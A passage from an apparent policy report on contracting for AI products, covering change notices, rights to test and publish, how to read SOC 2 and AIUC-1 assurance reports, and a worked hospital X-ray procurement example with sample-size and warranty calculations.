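AI vendors can change a product overnight, and the buyer's test results then apply only to the old version. The contract can require advance notice of changes, time to retest, and access to the old version until the buyer has finished retesting.

A vendor might avoid giving notice of a change by keeping the same version number. It could change a chatbot's hidden instructions, or use quantization, which compresses a model to make it cheaper to run but may alter its answers. The contract should require notice of any change that could affect results. Rerunning a fixed set of test cases every month would help the buyer detect changes the vendor didn't mention.

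Buyers need a separate clause to learn about errors at other customers. If 20 hospitals each see one strange failure a year, each may dismiss it as chance, while the vendor could recognise a pattern. Buyers can ask the vendor to tell them about serious errors elsewhere within, say, ten days. But a vendor could blame errors on the customer's settings, or avoid investigating them so that it can say it didn't know about a fault. Requiring it to pass on every serious complaint it has not resolved within a month would make both harder. Confidentiality can also hide problems. Thirteen of the 86 sets of terms that Newman and Sawicki examined require disputes to stay confidential.

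### The right to test and publish

The buyer's right to test should last as long as the contract and allow the use of outside experts, since many buyers have no one who can design a good test. Banks especially need this right because, under SR 26-2, they are expected to keep checking vendors' products against real outcomes.

Vendors can grant this right and still obstruct it. They might reject every expert the buyer proposes, limit the number of test cases, or use a general confidentiality clause to stop publication. A contract can counter this by naming acceptable testers in advance, setting a minimum number of test cases, and stating that results are not confidential. It should also require the vendor to decide whether to allow publication before anyone knows the score. Otherwise the vendor could withdraw a result before publication, as several legal AI vendors did with Vals's benchmark.

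### How to read a SOC 2 report or an AIUC-1 certificate

Many vendors offer an existing report instead of a new test. For online services, the most common kind is a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a company's controls, such as how it restricts access to customers' data, against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The AICPA is revising those criteria and will accept comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

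AIUC-1, a newer standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is meant to test how AI agents behave, which SOC 2 was not designed to do. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reports that certification involves thousands of attack scenarios based on real incidents, and that testers check agents' behaviour at least quarterly. In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1. According to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026), the two organisations describe it as the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the joint certification is still in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027.

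The combination is better than a SOC 2 report alone, but it doesn't show how accurate a product will be on the buyer's own work. KPMG lists the legal AI company Harvey as AIUC-1 certified. A certified legal assistant might, for example, block every attempt to steal a client's documents and still cite the wrong case.

AIUC's independence is also open to question. It accredits the auditors who apply its standard, and a statement published by the audit firm Schellman describes AIUC's business as certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. Insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict if it bears some of the cost of claims, but it also gains when more companies seek certification. KPMG, which has a certified product, is joining the group that helps shape the standard.

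Desai, who runs Schellman, warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement. Before relying on either document, a buyer should check:

- **Product and version.** The report may cover the vendor's main platform but not its new AI agent.
- **Criteria.** Every SOC 2 report covers security. "Processing integrity", the category closest to accuracy, is optional.
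- **Dates.** A Type 1 report describes controls on a single day, while a Type 2 report tests them over a period of months.
- **Exclusions.** A vendor that builds on another company's model may leave that company's controls out.
- **Exceptions.** The auditor may have given a favourable overall opinion but listed failures further on.
- **Customer duties.** The conclusion may assume that customers have certain controls of their own.

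The vendor, not the auditor, writes the system description in a SOC 2 report. The AICPA has proposed new criteria for these descriptions, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). A vendor that wants a good report can still choose a narrow scope, so the buyer should compare the description with the product it intends to use.

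### One purchase from start to finish

All the numbers in this example are invented. A hospital group wants to buy the X-ray software whose vendor claims in its brochure that it "finds 90% of cases". The software costs $200,000 a year. It runs on the hospitals' own computers, so the vendor never receives the test images. When the group asks for details, the vendor says the 90% figure applies to version 3, with an alarm threshold of 0.4, on X-rays of adults.

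The group first works out how many cases it needs. It wants to know the detection rate to within five percentage points and expects a rate of about 85%. For an expected rate *p* and a margin *m*, the number of cases is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m²* = 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 196.

The group therefore picks 200 of last year's 430 collapsed-lung cases at random and adds 2,000 X-rays of patients without the condition. Two radiologists check every image. At a minute per image each, this takes about 73 hours combined and costs about $15,000.

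| Type of X-ray | Collapsed lungs | Found | Detection rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scanner | 140 | 125 | 89% | 84–94% |
| Portable scanner at the bedside | 60 | 39 | 65% | 53–77% |
| All | 200 | 164 | 82% | 77–87% |

The confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The vendor's 90% is outside the interval for all X-rays but well inside the one for fixed scanners. The software also raises false alarms on 160 of the 2,000 healthy patients, or 8%.

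The vendor then admits that it developed the software with very few bedside images. The limitation schedule records the 65% result and lists children as untested. The group decides to use the software only with fixed scanners and negotiates the fee down to $160,000, which saves more in the first year than the trial cost.

For the warranty, the group and the vendor agree to test the software each year on 300 new cases from fixed scanners, about a year's worth, and 2,000 healthy patients. The software must find at least 255 of the 300 cases (85%) and raise false alarms on no more than 10% of the healthy patients. The detection target is below the advertised 90% to allow for chance. If the software's true detection rate is 90%, it has less than a 1% chance of missing the target, but that chance rises to nearly 50% at a true rate of 85% and about 98% at 80%. A vendor that doubts its 90% figure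 therefore has a good reason to say so before signing.

If the software fails, the group gets a $40,000 credit and the vendor has 60 days to fix the problem. If it fails again on new cases, the group can cancel and recover the fee for the rest of the year.

Eight months later the vendor announces version 4, and the group reruns the original trial. This takes little work because the radiologists have already checked the images. Version 4 finds 132 of the 140 collapsed lungs on fixed scanners, up from 125, but it raises false alarms on 300 of the 2,000 healthy patients, or 15%. That is above the agreed limit, so the group keeps version 3 until the vendor finds a better threshold. Without the right to retest, the group would have learned of the problem only after its doctors started getting the extra false alarms.

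### Why vendors resist, and what they might accept

Some of vendors' reasons for refusing such terms are good. Trade secrets are a reason to keep training data and source code private, but a buyer can count the collapsed lungs a product misses without seeing either. If the cause of a limitation would reveal how the product works, the vendor can describe only its effect. It can also show the evidence to an outside expert under a confidentiality agreement.

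Liability is a stronger objection, because a signed list of flaws could become evidence in court. A contract can reduce this risk by protecting the vendor when a customer ignores a listed limitation, while keeping the vendor fully liable for known limitations it left out. Disclosing a limitation would then be safer for the vendor than omitting it. This would only partly solve the problem, because an injured patient who never signed the contract wouldn't be bound by its terms.

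According to Mack, vendors also argue that AI is too unpredictable for rigid warranties. That is a good reason not to guarantee that every answer will be right, but the X-ray warranty covers only a rate over 300 cases. Mack suggests tiered warranties or insurance as compromises.

Vendors may fear that a customer will publish a careless test or that a competitor will quote it out of context, and either could do real harm to a small company. The contract could require the customer to state the product version and settings it tested and to give the vendor 30 days to reply. This would serve other buyers much better than letting the vendor block publication.

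Cost is the hardest problem for small buyers. A clinic that pays $10,000 a year for software can't spend $15,000 on a trial, and a vendor can't afford to negotiate separately with every such clinic. The clinic may also have too few cases to measure accuracy precisely. If the software finds 18 of its 20 collapsed lungs, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Ten clinics could share a trial for $1,500 each and ask for a common set of terms. But they would need to report results separately where their scanners or patients differ, so a shared trial might need more cases.

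### Which methods have evidence behind them

Local testing has the best support. The studies of Epic's sepsis models showed that testing at individual hospitals reveals differences that are missing from a vendor's figures. No study has shown that buyers who run a trial before signing make better purchases, although that seems likely.

The evidence for outside testing and publication is more limited. Thomson Reuters gave researchers access to its Westlaw tool only after they had published a study without it, but that is one case. The successful reform in Gujarat included repeat measurements but also changed who chose and paid the auditors. Studies of model cards and transparency reports have mostly measured how complete the documents are, not whether buyers make better decisions after reading them. The joint SOC 2 and AIUC-1 certification is too new to have a track record.

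The arguments for limitation schedules, warranties tied to a score, and notices of changes and errors are reasonable but theoretical, and vendors might respond with vague lists, higher prices or a refusal to sell. A large public purchaser could test limitation schedules by requiring them in a random half of its AI contracts. After a year, it could compare how many serious faults had surprised users in each half and how much each half had cost.
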